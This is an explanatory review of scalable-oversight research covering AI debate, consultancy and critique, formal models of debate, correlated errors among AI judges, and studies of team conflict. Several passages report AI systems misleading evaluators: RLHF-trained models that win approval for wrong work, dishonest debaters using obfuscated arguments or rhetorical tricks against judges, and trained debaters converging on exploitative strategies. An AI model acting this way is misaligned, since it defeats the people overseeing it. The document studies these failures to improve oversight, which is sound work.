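# How much disagreement between AI critics helps a human judge reach the truth

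## What is being asked, and how disagreement can be measured

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how a person can check the work of an AI system that knows more or can do more than they can. In several of its methods, two or more AI systems (the critics) argue different sides of a question, and a person (the judge) reads their arguments and decides which answer is right. In many experiments, a weaker AI model replaces the human judge, which is cheaper and faster.

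These methods assume that critics who disagree will reveal errors the judge would have missed. Even if that is true, it leaves open how much disagreement a judge needs, what kind, and whether adding more eventually confuses the judge or strengthens a wrong belief.

Judges need help because a wrong answer can look right, and training can make this worse. Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and its computer programs. RLHF had not made the model better at either task, but it raised the rate at which people approved wrong work by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.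 Greater ability does not fix the problem by itself. *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) compared seven models and found that the most accurate ones tended to give justifications that were least useful to readers (also AI models) for telling right answers from wrong ones. The stronger models did worse mainly on their wrong answers.

### Debate, consultancy and critique

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, the paper that proposed debate as a safety method, imagine someone asking where to go on vacation. The choices are Alaska and Bali. Say that Bali would suit this traveler better, and that the only doubt is whether a passport will arrive in time. (It will, if the traveler pays for expedited service.)

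In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In one example, the judge is a traveler choosing between Alaska and Bali. The Alaska debater writes that the traveler can't go to Bali because the passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The traveler knew nothing about passport processing, but learns the fact that settles the matter because the Bali debater stood to lose by leaving it out.

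Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. A consultant assigned to argue for Alaska can mention the passport but not the expedited service, and the traveler learns about the service only by asking the right question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person deals with one expert who may be misleading them, with nobody else there to object.

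A written critique responds to an existing answer, and the critic need not defend a rival one. For example, one AI system recommends Alaska, and a second comments that the recommendation overlooks expedited passports. The judge reads both and decides whether the recommendation stands. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model summarized a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. People who had such critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics that caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer into a mistake the reviewer would not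 have made alone.

### Four amounts of disagreement

A researcher who wants to give the traveler more disagreement can do four different things.

| What changes | Less | More | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of critics | One debater for each destination | Three debaters for each destination | Even split, same tone, same total words |
| Split | Five advisers, all for Bali (5–0) | Three for Bali, two for Alaska (3–2) | Five advisers, one short statement each |
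| Intensity | Each debater praises its own destination and ignores the other | Each debater attacks the other's claims | Two debaters, same number of words |
| Length | One statement from each side | Three rounds of statements | Two debaters, equally combative |

In practice the four are hard to separate. Adding critics gives the judge more to read unless each critic writes less, which makes every argument less detailed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) held the total at 900 words over three rounds by giving a consultant 300 words per round and each of two debaters 150.

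Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, come closest to separating the effect of the number of advisers from the effect of how they split. They gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on questions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and recorded whether a panel of five divided 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. The experimenters set the number of advisers, but the split depended on the case. Advisers tend to agree on easy cases, so a judge who does better after a 5–0 panel than after a 3–2 panel may have had an easier question. To address this, Tsuchiya and Baba compared people's answers before and after the advice within each kind of split. That helps, though the majority's advice is also worse in the hard cases.

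*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) offers a useful design for studying intensity. In "double consultancy" the judge sees a case for each answer side by side, but neither consultant rebuts the other. Comparing this with debate should show what rebuttal adds, though the comparison is slightly confounded because the consultants were trained to win consultancies and the debaters to win debates. Intensity is lower still in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), where the AI systems work together to narrow their disagreement to a point that the judge can check. The two vacation advisers would agree that the answer depends entirely on the passport and leave the traveler to settle only that question.

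The length of a debate is the easiest feature to vary. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates of one round and of three in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. But a longer debate usually contains more information as well as more argument, so either could explain a benefit from length.

### Assigned and sincere disagreement

Suppose the traveler hears only that two critics disagree, before reading a word of what they wrote. In most debate experiments this is no news at all, because the protocol told one system to argue for Alaska and the other for Bali. Such disagreement is assigned. By Bayes' rule, the traveler should multiply the odds on Bali by

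P(critics disagree, if Bali is right) / P(critics disagree, if Alaska is right).

When critics are assigned to disagree, they do so whatever the truth is. Both probabilities are therefore 1, so the ratio is 1 and the disagreement doesn't change the odds, which means only the critics' arguments can help the judge.

Sincere disagreement arises when critics reach different answers on their own, and the split is evidence even before anyone argues. Suppose five advisers are each right 70% of the time, the accuracy Tsuchiya and Baba chose for theirs, and make their mistakes independently. A traveler who starts at even odds and hears *m* advisers for Bali and *n* for Alaska should end at odds of (0.7/0.3)^(*m*−*n*) for Bali. A 5–0 panel makes Bali 98.6% likely, a 4–1 panel 92.7%, and a 3–2 panel 70%, the same as a single adviser.

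Assuming that the critics' errors are independent probably overstates the value of their agreement. If the errors are correlated, meaning that the critics tend to be wrong on the same questions, agreement is weaker evidence. Five copies of one adviser would always vote 5–0, and they would be right 70% of the time, no more often than one adviser alone. The advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment were simple statistical models that had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped somewhat.

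Many protocols mix the two kinds. The original rules of Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues, one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway, and the other has to oppose it. The first debater's choice is informative, since it was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. But the judges could not use that information, because the researchers identified which debater had chosen its answer by relabeling debates they had already run.

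A critique, too, may reflect a real flaw or only an instruction to object. Saunders and colleagues forced their model to critique even perfect answers, and a reader who did not know this could take the existence of a critique as a sign that the answer was flawed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, told a critic of mathematical solutions either to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, or to present the strongest case against the solution whether or not it was correct. Under both instructions, the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, so the reward conflicted with the instruction to confirm correct solutions.

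Telling a system to disagree does not guarantee substantial disagreement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required each debater to hold a consistent position across the whole topic. They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift toward the same position and restate it in different words.

### What counts as help

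The obvious measure is judge accuracy, or how often the judge picks the right answer. Measuring it requires someone to know the right answer, but the method is meant for questions nobody can check. Researchers therefore test it on questions that they can check and the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used hard reading questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it.

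A judge's accuracy means little without a baseline to compare it with. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also had judges answer with no help, and they think consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A protocol can beat that baseline and still leave the judge no more accurate than with no help. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

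A second measure is calibration, or whether confidence matches accuracy. If a judge says "90% sure" on a hundred questions and gets 75 right, the gap is 15 points. Expected calibration error is the average of such gaps across levels of confidence, with more weight on the levels the judge uses most. Michael and colleagues also scored judges in a way that rewarded honest probabilities:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

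where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Leaving length aside, a judge who says 50–50 scores −1. Putting 90% on the right answer scores −0.15, and putting 90% on the wrong one scores −3.32. Confident mistakes cost a lot, as they would in real oversight, where an unsure judge can at least look for more help.

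Final accuracy can also hide how many judges a protocol misleads. If 50 of 100 judges start with the right answer, a protocol that corrects 15 judges and misleads 5 ends with 60 right, and so does one that corrects 40 and misleads 30. To detect this difference, researchers need each judge's answer before and after the protocol. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tracked such harmful reversals among people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. Tsuchiya and Baba measured how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who began right held out against incorrect advice. Someone who overrelies on the AI by always following it scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

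### Three possible curves

There are three simple guesses about how each of the four amounts relates to how much the judge is helped. The accuracies below are invented to show the shape of each relationship.

| Amount of disagreement | None | A little | Moderate | A lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More is better | 60% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| Inverted U | 60% | 68% | 72% | 62% |
| No relation | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

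The first two rows are identical up to "a little," so an experiment that compares no disagreement with a little can rule out the flat line but cannot distinguish a steady climb from a hump. It also cannot rule out a plateau, where some disagreement helps and more makes no difference.

It is also easy to find an inverted U where none exists. The usual test fits a quadratic curve, *y* = *ax* + *bx*², and checks whether it bends downward. But a quadratic cannot level off, because once it stops rising it has to fall. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, showed that under realistic conditions this test can classify a logarithm, which never stops rising, as an inverted U every time. His alternative fits one line to the low values of *x* and another to the high values, and accepts an inverted U only if the first line rises and the second falls, both with statistically significant slopes.

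Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, re-examined a published finding that workers are most creative when they use AI a moderate amount. 38% of the workers were at the bottom of the scale of AI use and fewer than 10% were at the top. The steep rise in creativity at the bottom made the fitted curve bend down at the top, and the inverted U was not significant under the two-lines test (*p* = .81).

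Convincing evidence of an inverted U for judges requires testing at least three levels of one specified quantity, with enough judges at the highest level to show a real drop. Evidence for "no relation" requires estimates precise enough to rule out any slope large enough to matter; failing to find a difference is not enough. When Kenton and colleagues cut their 2024 debates from three rounds to one, they found no significant change, which is consistent with either no relation or an inverted U that peaks at two rounds.

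Most debate studies test whether disagreement helps a judge, but they cannot show how the judge's accuracy changes with the amount of disagreement. Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues all compared two critics with one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) did the same and added a condition with no critic. Going from one critic to two also changes several things at once, because the judge hears a second side and hears each side attacked. In Khan and colleagues' standard debates, the judge also could not ask questions, while the judge in consultancy, the one-critic condition, could.

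## What formal models predict

### Why a lie should lose a debate

The 2018 argument for debate by Irving and colleagues rests on a few premises. The game is zero-sum and the judge names one winner, so a debater who notices a flaw in the other side's argument always has a reason to point it out. The debaters are also equally able, because one system learns by debating copies of itself. Otherwise, the judge might reward whichever side argues better. Finally, Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They describe this as an empirical claim, and it may hold only in some settings. Where it holds, honesty is the best strategy because a capable opponent will expose lies.

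The judge then only has to settle the last point in dispute. Suppose a judge who can check whether a single number is prime wants to know how many primes are below 100. There are 25, but one debater says 26. To defend this, the debater has to give a count for each half of the range. It says 15 for the numbers below 50, which is right, and 11 for the rest, which is one too many. The opponent challenges the upper half, and the debater has to split that count in the same way. After at most seven halvings, the dishonest debater has to claim that a specific number is prime, such as 91, and the judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13. Irving and colleagues use this method for ranges too large for anyone to count, since doubling the range adds only one step.

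"AI safety via debate" draws its general result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The paper models the human as a judge limited to polynomial-time computation, which means roughly that the time the judge needs grows at a manageable rate as questions get longer. Such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions alone (the class P), but can answer harder ones (NP) if an AI system supplies evidence that is easy to check. Each further round of rebuttal extends the range. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge answer any question in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best move in a turn-limited game of Go.

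The theorem predicts that longer debates should let a judge settle harder questions, and that two debaters are enough. Debate length is only one measure of the amount of disagreement, and the theorem assumes that the judge never loses track of the argument.

Debate also needs some evidence that the debaters cannot fake. In Irving and colleagues' only experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not change them. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

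### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works because the opponent can tell which half contains the false count. The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, which real ones lack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar debate that fails because the debaters' computing power is limited.

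In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that at least one claim is false, but neither knows which. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two large random primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, and nobody has published a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. An honest opponent can only guess which claim to challenge, and will probably pick an interval with no factor in it and lose. To the judge, the argument looks just like a sound one that has survived every challenge, and further rounds don't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit the problem to Barnes (2020) and note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

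One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) showed that an honest debater with limited computing power can then win. But this loses the main advantage of the prime-counting debate, where the debaters detailed only a tiny part of the argument.

Prover–estimator debate is designed to keep that advantage by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than choosing one to attack. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it down further, and the estimator gives probabilities for the new pieces. The prover gains points if these imply that the old probability was wrong in the direction it named, and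 loses points if they imply the opposite. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of the large number into ten intervals, one of which contains a factor. The estimator can give each interval a 10% chance of containing it. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick an empty interval, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. After another round the error falls to 1 point, and the prover earns almost nothing. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw, as long as the prover can't show where the estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this without much more computing power than the prover has.

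An honest prover can lose with a correct argument, because an estimator can defeat an argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. A correct argument wins only if it is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority would mean overturning a quarter of those favorable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10. If every available argument for a true answer is too unstable, the protocol rejects the answer.

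The guarantees are also weak and require a lot of computation. For an argument *d* levels deep, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(*d*+1), which is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and *d* is 3. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, that is about a billion. An early version of the main theorem was false because of how it defined stability, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a different protocol that can accept more delicate arguments, but it catches a wrong answer with probability ρ^(−*d*), or 1 in 64 in the same example, so the judge has to do more checking.

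Training may not produce honesty even where honesty is the winning strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading questions, both starting from a one-billion-parameter language model. Larger models stood in for the human at the end. The prover and estimator settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training learns, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. It is hard to be sure of this with models this small.

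### When the judge is wrong

All of these theorems assume that the human decides the final point correctly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes noise in human answers, which a protocol can manage by asking several times, from systematic error. If people are usually wrong about some kind of question, asking again gives the same wrong answer, and a debater can win by steering the debate toward such questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists avoiding systematic human error among the open problems for debate.

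Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces random error but can make systematic error worse. If five judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If a misleading debate lowers each judge's chance to 45%, the majority is right 41% of the time.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a debater can exploit human weaknesses in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and pick the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: anchoring the reader on early information, arguing fallaciously, adding empty jargon, or writing more. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed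 at least one of six AI judges, so the estimate applies to tricks that had passed this screening.

The judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The gap could come from speaking order or from some stories being harder than others, because there were only four stories and the order never varied within a story.

Both sides had equal access to the tricks, so the tricks don't necessarily favor the lie. But they weaken the link between being right and winning, and the premise that lies are harder to defend depends on that link.

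### What advocates reveal, and what they look for

Economists had already studied when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who each want a particular decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts assume that these parties can withhold facts but cannot misstate them, like the debaters who chose which pixels to show. A sophisticated judge may then not need a second party. For example, a traveler who knows that expedited passports matter, and that the adviser wants to sell a trip to Alaska, can take the adviser's silence about them as a sign that they are available. If the traveler counts every omission against the adviser, the adviser gains nothing by hiding facts.

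A naive traveler, who takes what the adviser says at face value, does need competition, but it works only if the parties' interests are opposed enough. Whenever the traveler is heading for the wrong decision, someone must prefer the right one and have the facts to bring it about. Two advisers who both earn more from Alaska would keep quiet about the passports, so in this model adding critics with the same interest does not help. The zero-sum rule in debate gives debaters opposed interests, but they can still misstate a fact that the judge cannot check.

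In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have the facts. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) studies how to get someone to look for them. Its key assumption is that pay can depend only on the final decision, not on the evidence. Evidence changes the decision only when it all favors one side, because evidence for both sides cancels out.

In a simplified version, a search for evidence on either side succeeds 60% of the time, and a neutral investigator earns a bonus if the decision changes. Searching one side earns the bonus 60% of the time. Searching both sides earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the investigator does better by searching only one side, however large the bonus. Suppose instead that there are two advocates, each of whom earns a bonus if its own side wins. An advocate can win only by searching, and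 one who searches wins 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4) even if the opponent searches too. A large enough bonus therefore leads both advocates to search.

This advantage of using two investigators disappears if the employer can pay for evidence directly, because one investigator can then do both searches. Debate training usually resembles the case where the employer can't pay for evidence directly, since the judge's verdict determines the reward.

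### What a split panel is worth

Sincere votes are evidence in themselves, unlike the positions of debaters and advocates. In the earlier example of five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 98.6% of the time when the vote is 5–0, 92.7% when it is 4–1 and 70% when it is 3–2. The 3–2 split is the least informative and also the most common. Exactly three advisers are right on 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9% of questions, and exactly two on 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ = 13.2%, so the judge sees a 3–2 split 44% of the time. Over all questions, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

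A majority's reliability depends on its margin of votes, not the size of the panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that an 8–6 majority among 14 advisers is right 84.5% of the time, the same as two advisers who agree.

Now suppose the judge is right 64% of the time alone, makes errors independently of the advisers, and disagrees with the majority. Before counting the advisers' votes, the odds that the judge is right are 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8 to 1. The votes alone give the majority odds of 69 to 1 at 5–0, 12.7 to 1 at 4–1 and 2.3 to 1 at 3–2. Dividing each by 1.8 leaves the majority more likely to be right in every case, but at 3–2 the probability is only 57%.

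So this judge should always follow the majority, which is right 83.7% of the time. Ignoring the panel only when it splits 3–2 lowers the judge's accuracy slightly, to 81.0%. Ignoring it whenever any adviser dissents lowers accuracy to 69.9%, no better than with a single adviser. Most of the panel's value comes from 4–1 splits, which a judge may mistake for a sign that the advisers can't agree.

Larger panels make this temptation stronger. The majority of 14 advisers is right 93.8% of the time, but at least two advisers will be on each side about 95% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues show that if advisers are less than 80% accurate, such splits eventually become more common than correct majorities as the panel grows. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the judge sees a split on 61% of questions even though the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, so disagreement on this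 scale is normal even when nothing has gone wrong.

### When the advisers make the same mistakes

If the five advisers' errors are fully correlated, their unanimous vote is worth no more than one adviser's. When a judge who is right 64% of the time disagrees with them, the advisers are 57% likely to be right, the same as the majority in a 3–2 split of independent advisers. A judge who assumed they were independent would estimate 97.5%.

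Real panels fall between these extremes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models AI juries by letting each juror's chance of being right vary from question to question, so that some questions are hard for all of them. The model predicted the accuracy of actual juries to within 2 percentage points. The middle rows below apply the same model to the five advisers, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors.

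| Advisers' errors | Split | How often it occurs | Majority is right | Majority is right when the judge disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Independent | 4–1 | 39% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Independent | 3–2 | 44% | 70.0% | 56.8% |
| Correlation 0.3 | 5–0 | 41% | 88.0% | 80.4% |
| Correlation 0.3 | 4–1 | 31% | 72.3% | 59.5% |
| Correlation 0.3 | 3–2 | 28% | 57.4% | 43.1% |
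| Identical | 5–0 | 100% | 70.0% | 56.8% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the panel agrees more often, but its agreement is less reliable. Its majority is right 74.4% of the time overall, so most of the gain from having five advisers is lost. After a 3–2 split, a judge who disagrees with the majority should now keep their own answer.

Some kinds of correlation even make unanimity worse evidence than a 4–1 split. If all five advisers repeat a single shared answer on 10% of questions and vote independently on the rest, a unanimous panel is right 87.3% of the time. A 4–1 majority is right 92.7% of the time, because a split can occur only when the advisers vote independently. Sasahara and colleagues point to earlier work on this "paradox of unanimity." The paradox doesn't arise in the model behind the table, so a judge would need to know how the advisers' errors are related as well as how strongly.

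### How often AI models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If so, more capable advisers will be right more often, but each extra adviser will add less.

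Most of the newer measurements come from panels of AI judges that grade answers. A useful way to summarize them is the number of independent votes that a panel is worth, which for *K* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is roughly

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ).

Five judges with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.3 independent votes, and adding more judges at that correlation can never raise the total above 3.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that one panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 by the formula above. *STRIVE* (2026) reports similar correlations for judges that assess how plausible a statement is. The average was 0.49 among the six judges that passed its quality test, and 0.27 between those six and five weaker ones. Voting hurt the five weaker judges, which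 scored 33% together, while the best of them scored 47% alone.

Voting adds little at best when the strongest judges share most of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-member juries from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

Some of this overlap may come from the tests rather than the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 questions that one automated judge had got wrong with high confidence. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on 82 of them. But when every judge disagrees with the answer key in the same way, the key itself is sometimes wrong.

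Advisers from different developers can still make correlated errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the models received the same prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that AI judges share pretraining data and post-training as well as model families. Training can also remove any independence they have. *Augur* (2026) proves that as judges learn to imitate a single teacher model more faithfully, the gain from having them vote shrinks to zero, however many judges there are.

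## Whether disagreement helps work teams on average

Since the mid-1990s, management researchers have surveyed thousands of work teams about how much their members disagree and compared the answers with how well the teams performed. These surveys cover real arguments, including the misunderstandings and bad tempers that formal models leave out. They are an imperfect guide to AI critics, though, because the team members who argue also make the decisions.

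### Task conflict and how researchers measure it

Organizational researchers long thought conflict hindered teams, though some distinguished arguments about the work from personal ones. *Exploring the Black Box* (Pelled, Eisenhardt and Xin, 1999) traces this distinction to 1954, when researchers called the two kinds "substantive" and "affective" conflict.

In 1994 and 1995 the management researcher Karen Jehn built a more hopeful theory on the distinction between relationship conflict, or personal friction, and task conflict, or disagreement about the content of the work. She predicted that relationship conflict would hurt a team but that task conflict could help, because it makes members examine the work more closely. Jehn expected this benefit on tasks without a standard solution. On routine tasks, where an established procedure works, arguing mostly gets in the way.

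Jehn (1997) interviewed and observed six work teams for *A qualitative analysis of conflict types and dimensions in organizational groups* and described a third kind of conflict, process conflict, which is about how to organize the work. Suppose a travel agency's staff must recommend either Alaska or Bali to a client. If they disagree about whether the client's passport will arrive in time, that is task conflict. If they disagree about who should call the passport office, that is process conflict. If two of them can't stand each other, that is relationship conflict.

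Most studies measure conflict with Jehn's questionnaire. For task conflict, members report how often people in their group "disagree about the work being done." For relationship conflict, one question is "How much friction is present in your work group?" (both quoted in De Dreu and Weingart, 2003, *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*). Universität Duisburg-Essen's catalog entry, *Intragroup conflict scale*, lists eight questions with answers from 1 ("None") to 5 ("A lot"). Researchers usually average the members' answers to give each team one score for each kind of conflict. *An Assessment and Refinement of Jehn's Intragroup Conflict Scale* (2002) points out that researchers widely adopted the questionnaire before anyone had published much evidence that it measured the two kinds well.

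The task conflict score doesn't match any one of the four amounts of disagreement. How often people disagree is closest to the length of the exchange, and how much their opinions differ is closer to the split. The average doesn't show how many people see a conflict. In a team of five, answers of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1 average 1.8, and so do answers of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1.

In *Skewed Task Conflicts in Teams*, Sinha, Janardhanan and colleagues (2016) studied 120 teams of business students playing a management game. Teams tended to do better when one or two members saw a lot of task conflict and the rest saw little, even after accounting for the average and spread of members' answers about conflict. However, members who see a conflict may not voice it, so the majority may not know that anyone disagrees.

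### Three meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, in this case correlations between task conflict and team performance. A negative correlation means that teams with more conflict tend to do worse. Unreliable measurement makes correlations look weaker than they are, so the researchers corrected for it.

De Dreu and Weingart pooled 25 samples of teams and found an average corrected correlation of −0.23 between task conflict (disagreement about the work itself) and team performance. The correlation for relationship conflict was almost the same, at −0.22. Textbooks were by then teaching that task conflict was largely useful, and De Dreu and Weingart concluded that people should stop assuming so. They excluded one outlier, Jehn's 1994 study, which found a correlation of +0.44. Including it would have made the average −0.20.

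Nine years later, de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, no longer found a strong negative relation. The average across 95 samples was −0.01. In the version of the analysis in de Wit's thesis (2013), which has the same title, the researchers also tested only the studies available to De Dreu and Weingart. They got much the same negative result, so the newer studies explain the change. Only five of the older studies were of decision-making teams, compared with 23 in the larger set.

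The latest update, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, has 211 samples and puts the average at −0.09. The uncorrected average was −0.06. Reliability was about 0.57 for task conflict and 0.88 for rated performance, and the correction divides by the square root of their product:

−0.06 / √(0.57 × 0.88) ≈ −0.085,

which agrees with the published −0.09 once one allows for the rounding of −0.06.

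Some of the change since 2012 comes from how the studies corrected for measurement error. De Wit and colleagues corrected for how consistently people answered the questions within a scale. Yuan and colleagues made a larger correction, based on how reliably the members' average answer measures their team. Their *Online Appendix* reports that the older method gives −0.07.

| Studies available by | Samples | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | 80% credibility interval |
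|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 25 | −0.23 | −0.26 to −0.20 | −0.46 to 0.00 |
| 2010 | 95 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.04 | −0.30 to 0.28 |
| 2023 | 211 | −0.09 | −0.14 to −0.04 | −0.48 to 0.30 |

(The first two meta-analyses reported 95% and 90% credibility intervals. The table converts them to 80% so that all three are comparable.)

A correlation of −0.09 is weak. Among teams with more task conflict than the median, about 53% would perform below the median, compared with 50% if conflict and performance were unrelated.

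A confidence interval describes how precisely researchers know the average correlation, and it narrows as they add studies. A credibility interval describes how much the true correlation varies from one setting to another. Adding studies improves the estimate of that variation but doesn't reduce the variation itself. Similarly, researchers could know the average height of adults to within a millimeter, and adults would still differ by many centimeters.

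The latest confidence interval is entirely below zero, so the average relation is probably negative. But the credibility interval runs from −0.48 to 0.30. If the correlations follow a bell curve, task conflict is associated with better performance in about 38% of settings. The average is therefore a poor prediction for any particular kind of team, let alone for a judge.

### Better decisions, or worse teamwork

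A judge of AI critics has to decide correctly, so the results on decision quality matter most. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict had a correlation of +0.19 with decision quality in the eight samples that measured it, and −0.21 with general team effectiveness in 99 samples. The difference is statistically significant. De Wit and colleagues also found a more positive relation for decision quality than for overall performance.

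However, this is weak evidence that disagreement improves decisions. With only eight samples, the confidence interval for decision quality runs from −0.29 to 0.67, so task conflict could go with noticeably worse decisions or much better ones. Decision quality also doesn't necessarily mean choosing a true answer. Both of the later meta-analyses define a decision-making task as one where the team must reach agreement and no answer is demonstrably right.

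Student teams in simulation exercises provide the closest thing to an objective score, because nobody rates the result. Across 17 samples of these teams, the correlation was −0.04 (confidence interval −0.16 to 0.08). The strongly negative result for effectiveness may therefore partly reflect how people rate teams, since an unpleasant meeting can lower someone's opinion of a team without making its work worse. De Wit and colleagues suggest something similar, although they found no significant difference when they directly compared objective and subjective measures.

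The meta-analyses also differ on Jehn's prediction that task conflict would do more good on non-routine work. De Dreu and Weingart found the opposite, with correlations of +0.04 for production teams and −0.20 for decision-making teams. De Wit and colleagues found no difference after accounting for other features of the studies. The figures from Yuan and colleagues are consistent with Jehn's prediction, at about −0.34 for production and service tasks and −0.05 for decision-making tasks.

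### When task conflict comes with personal friction

In all three meta-analyses, task conflict looks worse for performance in studies where it is closely tied to relationship conflict. De Dreu and Weingart found a correlation between task conflict and performance of −0.10 where the tie was weak and −0.35 where it was strong. The regression by Yuan and colleagues predicts a correlation of +0.07 (not significantly different from zero) in a sample where the two kinds of conflict are unrelated, and −0.29 where they are correlated at 0.9.

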